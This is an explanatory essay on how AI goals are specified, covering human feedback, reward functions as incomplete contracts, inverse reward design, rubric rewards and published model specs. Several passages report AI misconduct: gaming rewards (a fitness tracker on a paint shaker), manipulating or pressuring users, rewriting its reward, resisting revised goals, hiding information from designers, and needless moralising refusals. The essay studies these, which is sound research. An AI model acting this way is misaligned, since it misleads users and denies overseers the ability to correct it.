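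Comparisons by AI models are much cheaper than comparisons by people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI judgments are consistent but biased, so the AI errors don't cancel out. Using AI judges also changes the case for judging behaviour, because it can require developers to write down more of the goal. A person may recognise a good answer without being able to say why, but someone has to tell an AI judge what to look for, often through written principles or a rubric.

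The remaining premise is that a system can generalise from the judgments it gets. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because networks already learn concepts that nobody has defined exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. However, a reward model has to be right about behaviour that the agent hasn't tried yet, or it can't steer the agent towards better behaviour and away from worse. Some mistakes are also too harmful to learn from afterwards. For example, there are emails that an assistant should never send, and it has to learn this without sending one. Collecting feedback only at the start of training is especially risky, because the agent soon does things that nobody has judged.

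### A helper without a theory of human values

In a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*, Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, rejected the idea that AI systems should aim to support human values directly. "You don't want to actually have to know what human values are," he said, or at least not very much. He thought it better to build an assistant and to choose tasks for which a rough idea of good behaviour is enough.

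Irving gives the example of an assistant opening a bank account for a user. At first, the assistant lists every step it would take and the user approves each one, which is safe but far too slow. The assistant then learns to predict which steps the user would approve, and acts without asking only when it is very confident of approval. No one has to give it a general account of what the user values.

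Irving attaches several conditions to this. The user has to be able to trust what the assistant tells them, which Irving considers the hardest part, and raters may reward answers that merely sound clever. The prediction of what the user would approve must also be accurate. The assistant shouldn't help a would-be bomber, so other people's judgments have to count as well as the user's. Counting them brings some human values back in, though fewer than a full account would need.

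Shah has similarly argued that a well-motivated system wouldn't have to work out people's values for itself, because it could ask them. It would explain the options and their consequences clearly. If the phrasing of a question was likely to affect the answer, it would ask the person how they wanted it phrased.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system is "well-motivated". A hostile system could ask all the required questions and still manipulate the answers. Even a friendly one has to know when to ask. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" normally wastes the user's time, but it matters a great deal if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. To tell the two cases apart, the system must already know quite a lot about what people care about.

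One response is that people help each other all the time without a full theory of each other's values. Armstrong answers that human helpers start with an understanding of how human minds work, and that they couldn't help a sufficiently alien creature until they had learned how it thinks. Both sides accept that a system can behave well without knowing all human values, but they disagree about how much it must know before it can ask useful questions. Leike and colleagues suggest that a system that has already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation for other tasks may need much less feedback to learn what a user wants.

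### People who don't know what to ask for

The people in the backflip and bank account examples already know what they want. A study of social media feeds comes closer to the case of someone who doesn't. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) looked at people who are bored with what an app shows them but can't name an alternative. In preliminary interviews, nine of 12 regular users described this experience, and one said they would open the search box and just stare at it.

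For the main experiment, Xie and Qi recruited 28 people and gave them feeds in which about 80 percent of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. Participants had 15 minutes with each interface and no set goal. Everyone tried a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Then 14 got a chat window that opened with "How can I help you?" and waited for a reply. For the other 14, the AI began by describing their feed, for example as 75 percent food and fashion with occasional pauses on travel posts. It offered options to click, asked at most one further question, and gradually mixed in new posts.

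| Interface | Categories browsed (average) | Seconds until first new kind of post (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feed | 2.8 | 412 |
| Search box | 4.6 | 198 |
| Chat that waits | 4.1 | 247 |
| AI speaks first | 7.4 | 89 |

People in the group where the AI spoke first typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 73 in the group that had to open the chat themselves. They also rated the effort lower, at 2.7 rather than 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and felt no less in control. Seven people, half of the second group, didn't open the chat in the first five minutes. Four of them said afterwards that they hadn't known what to say, and the other three hadn't noticed the icon.

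This supports the idea that reacting is easier than writing a request from scratch, but Xie and Qi changed several things at once. The options, the follow-up question and the gradual mixing all came with the AI's opening remark, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. A version of the waiting chat with clickable suggestions would have helped separate their effects. The main measure also favours the system that shows people more variety, which isn't the same as giving them what they wanted. Participants did report more pleasant surprises when the AI spoke first (5.7 against 4.3 out of seven), but they used it only once, with a fixed collection of 320 posts.

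As well as accepting or rejecting posts, much as a rater compares clips, these participants read a description of their own habits and chose among written requests. One would never have thought of asking for "something new", but knew on seeing the option that it was exactly right. The argument for feedback requires this kind of recognition, but here the participant recognised a written goal. In the first round, 13 of the 14 people in this group only clicked. By the third, four of the nine still using the assistant had begun to type their own requests.

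## The case for treating the written goal as an incomplete contract

People who delegate work to each other also combine written instructions with feedback, writing down enough to get started and expecting to settle the rest as it comes up. Economists and legal scholars have studied such agreements, called incomplete contracts, for decades. Some alignment researchers think a reward function is better understood as one of these contracts than as a full statement of the goal. On this view, a person should write something down, but neither the person nor the system should treat it as everything the person wants.

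### Peas and hurricanes

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's payment for every action in every circumstance. Under this contract, the agent earns the most by doing exactly what the principal wants. A reward function has the same form because it assigns a number to every action in every situation.

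People rarely, if ever, write a complete contract. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties probably don't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists have given for such gaps and match them to reasons why rewards go wrong.

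| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee every circumstance | The designer doesn't think of some side effect |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Working out and coding more cases costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify whether someone had met the term | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
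| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |

In the boat race, OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee the circling. The time it takes to write out preferences is a separate problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes designers who could write out theirs given enough time, but who don't know before they start which version will be right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use driving as an example of rewards that nobody knows how to implement. A designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder.

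They conclude that misstated rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, designers should look for the imperfect reward function that works best rather than a perfect one.

A contract with more gaps may be the better one. If a school pays its teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, they spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can therefore be the better contract. For the same reason, a designer who can't reliably reward considerate driving may have to weaken the reward for speed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds a theory of specification gaming on Holmström and Milgrom's result.

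Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer an analogy and a research agenda rather than a method. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their paper as mostly a conceptual framework, and turns the principal-agent relationship into an optimisation problem that developers can solve to improve a model's answers while it is in use.

### Gaps that people leave on purpose

Sometimes the parties could write a fuller contract and choose not to, because they expect to know more later. Suppose the teacher has to plan one day of their October holiday in June. A hike is worth 10 to them if it's dry and 0 if it rains, a museum is worth 6 either way, and the chance of rain is one half. If they decide in June, the best they can do is the museum, worth 6. If they leave the day open and decide that morning, they get

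0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

The gap is worth 2, so they should leave it unless waiting costs them more than that, perhaps because the museum sells out.

The teacher could get the same 8 by writing "hike if it's dry, otherwise the museum", but only because they already know they will find out whether it's dry. They couldn't write a clause in June for discovering on the second day that they can't stand guided tours. Leaving a gap has an advantage over writing more when the teacher can't anticipate what they will learn.

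AI developers can either work out a fuller reward now or put off some decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that putting them off carries a risk if the system is already in use, because it may do harm before better information arrives. They also mention a version in which a third party completes the contract later, as a court does when it knows more than the parties did when they signed.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, separates two situations that call for revision. In the first, a complete reward exists, but the person finds it easier to supply in pieces. In the second, the person doesn't yet know how good the options are, so writing complete incentives at the start would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell also proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective can make the person worse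 off by an unlimited amount, which is another reason to plan for revisions.

Hadfield-Menell studies the second situation with a simple game. There are several options, and each gives a reward with a fixed probability that nobody knows. In every round, the person suggests an option, the assistant picks one, and only the person sees whether it gave a reward. Some simulated people followed a crude rule. They suggested the last option again if it gave a reward, and otherwise suggested a different one at random. Without an assistant, someone who follows this rule never settles on the best option. But each suggestion shows the assistant whether its last choice gave a reward, and Hadfield-Menell proves that the assistant can use this information to learn as efficiently as if it saw the rewards itself.

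So in this game, a person can get what they want without stating it or even working it out. But the assistant has to know which rule the person is following. In the simulations, assistants trained for one way of learning often made things worse for people who learned another way. Real people's reactions are also harder to interpret than a choice between staying and switching.

### The vase nobody mentioned

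The farmer and the buyer can safely leave the hurricane out of their contract because they expect the same customs and courts to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think alignment researchers have the most to learn from this part of the analogy. They use a standard example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it ignores the vase and knocks it over. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either.

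But the person's contract has *implied terms* as well as written ones. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so the employer can count on the worker to avoid the vase. The worker can also count on being excused from finishing the job if the employer locks them out.

A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not fit every case. The boxes might hold equipment for urgent medical treatment, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would hurt their chances of recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing a community's values for every such case is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can predict whether people in a given setting would condemn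 an action, and that count this against the action. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on outside norms in this way.

Unlike the box-carrying robot, which has no information about norms, language models learn many norms from their training text, but they can still apply the wrong ones. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues extend the contract analogy to language models and list several ways to supply the missing terms, including written constitutions. They also see gaps in the objective as an opportunity, because the people a system affects can help decide how to fill them.

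However, norms can't fill every gap. The teacher's assistant could use them to rule out a hotel in the path of a hurricane, but not to work out whether this teacher cares more about quiet or the sea. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning a person's preferences as separate research programmes. The analogy with contracts is most helpful for things that nearly everyone would object to, which are also the things people are least likely to write down.

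### An employee with no interests of its own

An obvious objection to comparing AI systems with employees is that only employees have interests of their own. An employer has to give employees a reason to put the job first, but the designers of an AI system choose its goal and could simply give it the same goal they have.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that the system's goal comes from the reward its designers state, which may differ from what they want. Once training starts, any difference works like a conflict of interest. They call a system *weakly strategic* if it scores well on its own reward even when this leaves the person worse off. The circling boat fits, though it had no plan to deceive anyone. A *strongly strategic* system would go further, for example by rewriting its reward, altering its hardware or manipulating people.

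Strongly strategic systems would be a problem for anyone who plans to revise the reward later. When people renegotiate a contract, someone who does well under the old terms can demand payment for giving them up. A system that does well under its first reward might likewise resist a new one, or withhold information that would lead its designers to change that reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should consider this when they write the first reward, although they describe their ideas about such systems as speculative. One possible remedy is to make the system uncertain about what its reward should be. It would then have a reason to welcome corrections, because it could learn about its goal from them.

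### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a way to give a system this kind of uncertainty. The system treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. People often interpret each other's words this way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we assume that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all".

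The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, training setting) × P(true)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(true) is the probability the system gives to a candidate for the true reward before it sees what the designer wrote. The middle term is the probability that a designer who wanted that candidate would have written this reward for this training setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers usually write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, but sometimes make mistakes:

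P(written | true, training setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour is in the training setting, according to the true reward. The number β (beta) stands for the designer's skill. When β is zero, designers choose rewards at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best one.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she can write only two rewards. One penalises grass, which sends the robot along a dirt path, and the other ignores grass, which sends it straight across the lawn. If Alice cares about the lawn, the path is worth 3 to her and the lawn route 1. If she doesn't care, the path is worth 2 and the lawn route 3, because it's quicker. She writes the reward that penalises grass. With β at 1, the probability that she would do so is

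exp 3 / (exp 3 + exp 1) = 0.88 if she cares about the lawn

exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 3) = 0.27 if she doesn't

If the robot initially assigned the two possibilities equal probability, the probability that she cares about the lawn is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A robot that took the reward literally would set this probability to 1.

Now the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. She designed the reward for a place with only grass and dirt, where a robot that avoids lava and one that ignores it would behave the same way. The middle term of Bayes' rule is therefore the same whether or not she wants lava avoided, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. It can't conclude that lava is harmless just because she didn't penalise it.

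Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the lava being disastrous. Driving through is worth 8 if the lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, and going around is worth 6 in both cases. On average, driving through is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, so a robot that maximised the average would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate reward functions and have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The worst case is −2 for the lava and 6 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

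They tested this in small simulated worlds where lava covered about 5 percent of the map. In the simplest versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and it still did much better than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a program that first classified each square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. The same method also reduced a simple kind of specification gaming. When one of two sensors misclassified lava as the target, the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

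This reading suits rewards that people reach by trial and error, as the driving researchers did. Their rewards are decent evidence that the resulting behaviour was good in the simulator, and inverse reward design uses them only for that. They are poor evidence of how many crashes the researchers would accept on a real road.

The method also has drawbacks. A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. Planning for the worst also requires a point of comparison, because rewards have no natural zero. If standing still counts as zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot will tend to stand still. And the method can't recover a true reward that isn't close to any of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be most useful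 for deciding when the robot should ask its designer a question.

### One room at a time

If a written reward is only evidence, a designer can write several that disagree. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses this to address a common problem, in which a designer adjusts the reward until a household robot behaves well in the kitchen, then finds that the robot now misbehaves in the living room. The paper's method lets people write a separate reward for each room. The system multiplies the probabilities from all of them to infer which true rewards would explain the whole set, then plans with the average of the result.

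They tested this with 30 people on a grid of coloured terrains and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to set the weights, separately for each environment and once for all environments together. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average, and participants found it easier. In new environments, the resulting behaviour had 69.8 percent less *regret*, meaning the reward a robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

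The advantage of separate rewards depends on the separate problems being simpler than the whole. In further studies on the grid, it mostly disappeared when every map contained all five terrains, because people then had to weigh all five against each other each time. It also mostly disappeared when each map had only two terrains, which made both methods easy. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, separate rewards no longer saved a significant amount of time, though they still led to better behaviour.

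Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take and asked them to find weights that would produce it. This let the researchers measure regret exactly, but participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The studies therefore show that people can put a known goal into numbers more easily in pieces, but not whether writing in pieces helps someone discover the goal.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, came closer to that question. They observe that designers already write a reward, run into a case where it fails, and revise it. Their system looks for those cases in advance. It keeps a set of candidate rewards, as in inverse reward design, and picks the situation where the designer's next answer should narrow the set the most. The designer watches how the car would behave in that situation and writes a new reward.

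Fourteen robotics experts used the system to design a reward for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They aimed for the driving they personally preferred, so there was no correct reward to compare theirs with. He and Dragan therefore counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, stopping or leaving the road. Rewards from their method led to fewer violations on average than rewards from randomly chosen situations or from those that looked hardest. One of the most useful situations had only two other vehicles on the road, and the car still crashed. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules, and the experts could see that this was bad driving.

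All the experts came from He and Dragan's institution, and the rules measured the researchers' idea of bad driving, not each expert's. The system can also only propose situations that its simulator can produce, so it wouldn't have shown anyone lava unless somebody had added lava to the simulator. Even so, the study is a good example of the middle view, because the experts needed a written reward to see what behaviour it would lead to, and had to see that behaviour to find out what was wrong with the reward.

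### A reward that changes with its user

The most ambitious version of this idea, proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) for agents that learn mostly from their own experience, keeps revising the reward while the system is in use. Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, object to ordinary human feedback because raters usually judge an action before anyone knows how it turns out. For example, an expert can only guess from a recipe whether a cake will be good, but someone who has eaten it knows.

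Silver and Sutton would therefore base rewards on measurable results. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a network would turn this into a reward that combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be their exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would adjust the mix of measurements to raise that satisfaction. The agent would learn from a constant stream of measurements, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

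In contract terms, this is planned renegotiation. Silver and Sutton compare it to how people set goals for each other and change them when someone exploits them. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. Silver and Sutton argue that with an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that happened. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as there is none between people.

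In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) replies that the agent can game both the measurements and the feedback. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. The user would presumably complain, and the network would change the reward. But if the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable agent could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

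Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the mix would help. If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every possible weighting of 100 measurements, it doesn't matter how cleverly the network chooses the weights. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". The argument depends on the claim that every mix is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples and a challenge to propose a safe one. This doesn't prove the claim, but Silver and Sutton don't offer a safe mix either.

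The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward works well today and will keep working for a while. But Byrnes thinks it will stop working when agents can plan well enough to work around corrections and hide whatever would prompt them. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that people notice the problem and that their concern still changes the reward.

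*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) defines two properties that would help here. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. It is *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment, and every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Suppose a fitness assistant has to find out whether its user wants to run a marathon or just walk more. If it learns from conversations, it could talk the user into walking, which is easier to achieve. If it learns only from a note the user wrote beforehand, it can't change the answer, but neither can the user, even if they discover during training that they hate running.

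## Written principles revised case by case

Companies that build language models write a long prose document describing how a model should behave, train the model on it, and rewrite passages when real cases turn out badly. This approach falls between fixed instructions and ongoing feedback. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

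Unlike a reward function, a written principle such as "be honest" needs a reader to work out what it requires in a particular case. A reader with some discretion might avoid the mistakes people make when they set rewards as numbers, or might make different ones.

### Rules that no user can change

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and the current one on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the new version's core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These can conflict, for example when a user asks for help hurting someone, so OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version set out five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the one it replaced and finds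 the ranking essentially unchanged.

The root rules are at the top level, and nobody can override them. They mostly forbid things that could cause serious harm. The next level is rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance by a user's age, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

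OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI keeps firm rules to a minimum. The company expects AI to become basic infrastructure, so a rule that nobody can override will restrict many people with different needs. Defaults are the company's best guess at what people want when they haven't said. They make behaviour predictable and save users from writing full instructions each time.

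Telling an intelligent model to be helpful and safe isn't enough, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. But an instruction such as "be honest" leaves open whether a kind white lie is acceptable. Under the Model Spec, the model should not tell white lies but should still be polite.

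The ranking has an advantage over a weighted sum because a user's preference, however strong, can't outweigh a root rule. But the ranking can't settle a conflict between two root rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI had the model default to inaction in that case. Inaction can also do harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may do more damage than one that finishes.

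OpenAI also wants models to use judgment when instructions don't cover a case, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. But it limits that judgment. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. By the same rule, an assistant could remind the teacher that they usually prefer quiet places, but it couldn't book an inland cottage after they asked for a beach resort.

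### Reasons instead of a list

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its earlier constitution was basically a list of principles, but according to The Decoder, the company concluded that models also need to understand why certain behaviour matters. The constitution it published in January 2026 keeps rigid rules only for *hard constraints*, things Claude should never do, and explains the reasoning behind the rest.

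Anthropic gives three reasons for favoring broad principles and judgment over specific rules. Rules can fail to anticipate situations where one action is still best. Anthropic also considers Claude capable enough to exercise judgment without a rigid checklist, as people trust an experienced senior professional to do. Finally, it expects broad principles to carry over to new situations better than specific rules that a model follows mechanically.

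The two documents are written for different readers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude as its primary audience and itself as the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be. OpenAI writes mainly for people, including its own staff and outside critics. It wants a reader to be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. Answers are harder to classify this clearly under a text built around judgment, although the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* points to features of the constitution that narrow the range of interpretations, such as defined terms, ranked priorities and many worked examples.

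OpenAI compares its approach to a written constitution whose details courts work out by ruling on particular cases. It revises its principles in response to confusing wording, failures in use and new products, and it uses short examples to show how a principle applies in borderline cases. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and opening with a list of ethical questions counts as a violation.

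Mowshowitz objects that many of the examples added in October 2026 are too easy, because several considerations point to the same answer. They don't teach a model or a human reader what to do when those considerations conflict. Similarly, courts learn little about which rule should take priority from a precedent in which every rule leads to the same result.

### How a document becomes a reward

A training algorithm needs numbers, so developers have to turn written principles into numbers. The usual method goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. An assistant model drafted answers to harmful requests, criticised each draft against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained the assistant on the rewritten answers. The assistant then produced pairs of answers, and a judge model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle.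 The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with people's choices, and trained the assistant to score well on it. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the judge model, using the written principles, compared them for harm.

The Decoder reports that the list has since grown into a long explanation, which Anthropic also uses to create synthetic training data. The text now affects both the examples a model learns from and how its answers are judged. Developers have started to score answers against rubrics, often with a separate rubric for each request.

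*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. A judge model gives each answer points on every criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points the answer receives. Suppose a holiday rubric gives 4 points for asking before booking anything and 12 for everything else. A plan that books flights without asking but is otherwise perfect scores 12 out of 16, or 0.75. A plan that asks first but earns only half the other points scores 10 out of 16, or 0.63. Whoever wrote the rubric may have meant asking first as a firm rule, but it counts for only 4 of the 16 points in the reward.

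The author could give zero to any plan that breaks the rule, but training would still maximise the average score. An assistant that breaks the rule one time in a hundred and otherwise scores 0.9 averages about 0.89, which beats an assistant that always asks first and scores 0.8. This is the same problem as the car and its crashes. A larger penalty discourages violations more but doesn't make the rule absolute. Training can therefore turn a strict ranking in the document back into a trade-off, which is one reason to support firm rules with monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

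### Looking for faults in the text

Contradictions in a specification may go unnoticed until a request forces a choice between two principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Some divergence is expected because the companies want different things, but strong disagreement also predicted problems in the specifications, including contradictory principles and ambiguous passages. Models that judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification agreed only moderately, so a reward based on such judgments depends partly on which model a developer picks as judge.

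Rubrics are shorter and more specific, but people make mistakes in them too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe nine ways a rubric can fail, such as subjective wording, missing criteria, criteria that a system can easily game, and badly chosen weights. They examined expert-written rubrics for two benchmarks, one of professional tasks and one of command-line work. For each task, five imaginary specialists voted on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight.

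In the teacher's rubric, for example, if price is worth 5 points out of 100, a holiday costing three times the budget can still score 95. The finding about experts is less certain, because a language model played all five. It shows that the experts' weights differ from the model's assessment of what matters, and in some cases the experts may have been right.

Aich and colleagues also tested whether damage to good rubrics could be identified. They made 720 damaged versions of 60 rubrics, for example by merging or deleting criteria. A simple statistical classifier used 17 measurements of each rubric, including the specialists' votes, and identified the type of damage correctly 75 percent of the time. A leading language model that only read the rubrics was correct 57 percent of the time, and it recognised undamaged ones only 18 percent of the time. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the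 classifier used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, while the language model was given one rubric at a time. Still, developers who ask a model to check their rubrics should expect many false alarms.

Merging several criteria into one raises the criteria's average measured relevance, even though it makes the rubric harder to apply. A developer who revised rubrics to raise that average would be optimising another proxy.

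### Learning the criteria from comments

People who can't write a good rubric may still be able to mark up a draft. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to recover experts' criteria from their margin comments. A language model reads a set of comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion includes when it applies, what to object to, how it differs from similar criteria, and examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict what an expert would write about passages the expert has already commented on, and records which criteria it relied on. A later step compares the predictions with the real comments and revises the criteria that led to mistakes.

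The researchers tested this on nine tasks, using comments the system hadn't seen. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 10 for how closely it matched the substance of the real comment.

| What the model had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 |
| The first rubric | 4.66 |
| The revised rubric | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from having a written rubric at all, and revising it added a little more. The gain was much larger on the seven of nine tasks that used synthetic comments based on existing rubrics, where there was a rubric to recover. On those tasks, the full method raised the average from about 2.2 to 4.6. On the two tasks with real comments, reviews of research proposals and of essays, it raised the average only from about 5.5 to 6.1.

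Real reviewers may not have a rubric in mind, and their standards can shift as they read, which researchers call criteria drift. The system also had an easier job than a reviewer, because the researchers told it which passages to comment on. Even so, a learned rubric has an advantage over a reward model fitted to the same feedback, because an expert can read it and remove any criterion that misrepresents them.

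### Replacing criteria as the model improves

A fixed rubric can also stop improving a model once the model meets its criteria. In the setup Tian and colleagues use, a model writes several drafts for each request, and training favours the drafts that score above the group's average. Once every holiday plan is under 900 euros, the price criterion gives each plan the same points. This raises the average by as much as it raises each score, so the criterion no longer affects what the model learns.

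Their method, RARE, replaces some of the criteria on which every current draft gets full marks and keeps the rest. A second model compares the drafts and writes new criteria for differences the rubric doesn't yet capture. The researchers tried criteria that reward a good quality, criteria that penalise a flaw, and a mixture of both. They trained a small language model to write video scripts and tested it on 596 new requests, using twelve fixed measures of quality.

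| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None for this task | 63.7 |
| A fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| New criteria for good qualities | 74.0 |
| New criteria of both kinds | 74.6 |
| New criteria for flaws | 75.8 |

Two earlier methods of revising rubrics, adapted to this task, did slightly worse than comparable fixed rubrics, so revision isn't enough by itself. Those methods can drop criteria that still separate good drafts from bad ones, while RARE replaces only criteria that no longer do.

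The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the rubrics, revised them and graded the final scripts, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences. People who compared the scripts blind also favoured those from RARE, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The method learns about weaknesses in the drafts, but no person tells it which ones matter to them. A holiday rubric revised this way might start to penalise long waits between trains even though the teacher enjoys the station cafés.

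### The faults that discretion removes

Letting the reader use discretion is most useful when the author forgot something. A judge model that has learned that people care about vases can mark down a robot for breaking one, even if the document mentions only boxes. In this respect, prose has a clear advantage over a reward function, which gives no weight to anything its author left out.

Discretion helps less with mistakes about how much things matter. Someone writing a reward function has to choose a number, but someone writing a document can say that the model should balance usefulness against harm and leave the balance to the reader. The reader then applies an exchange rate that nobody has written down, so nobody can do the arithmetic that Knox and colleagues did for the driving rewards. Developers can only infer the rate from many cases. OpenAI has published test scenarios partly for this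 purpose, to check whether models interpret the Model Spec as it intended.

Interpreting a principle correctly during training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave correctly later either. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. The agent that followed the expert bot had this problem, and better wording wouldn't necessarily fix it.

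Reading a text with discretion mostly avoids errors of omission, but it moves errors of weighting into the interpretation, where they are harder to see. Revising the text case by case exposes some of them. When a model gives a bad answer, people can argue about the passage behind it and settle on one reading. OpenAI was surprised to find that its staff could often agree once they had written the trade-offs down precisely enough. This is the company's impression of its own process, but it suggests that exact wording can help a group find out what it disagrees about.

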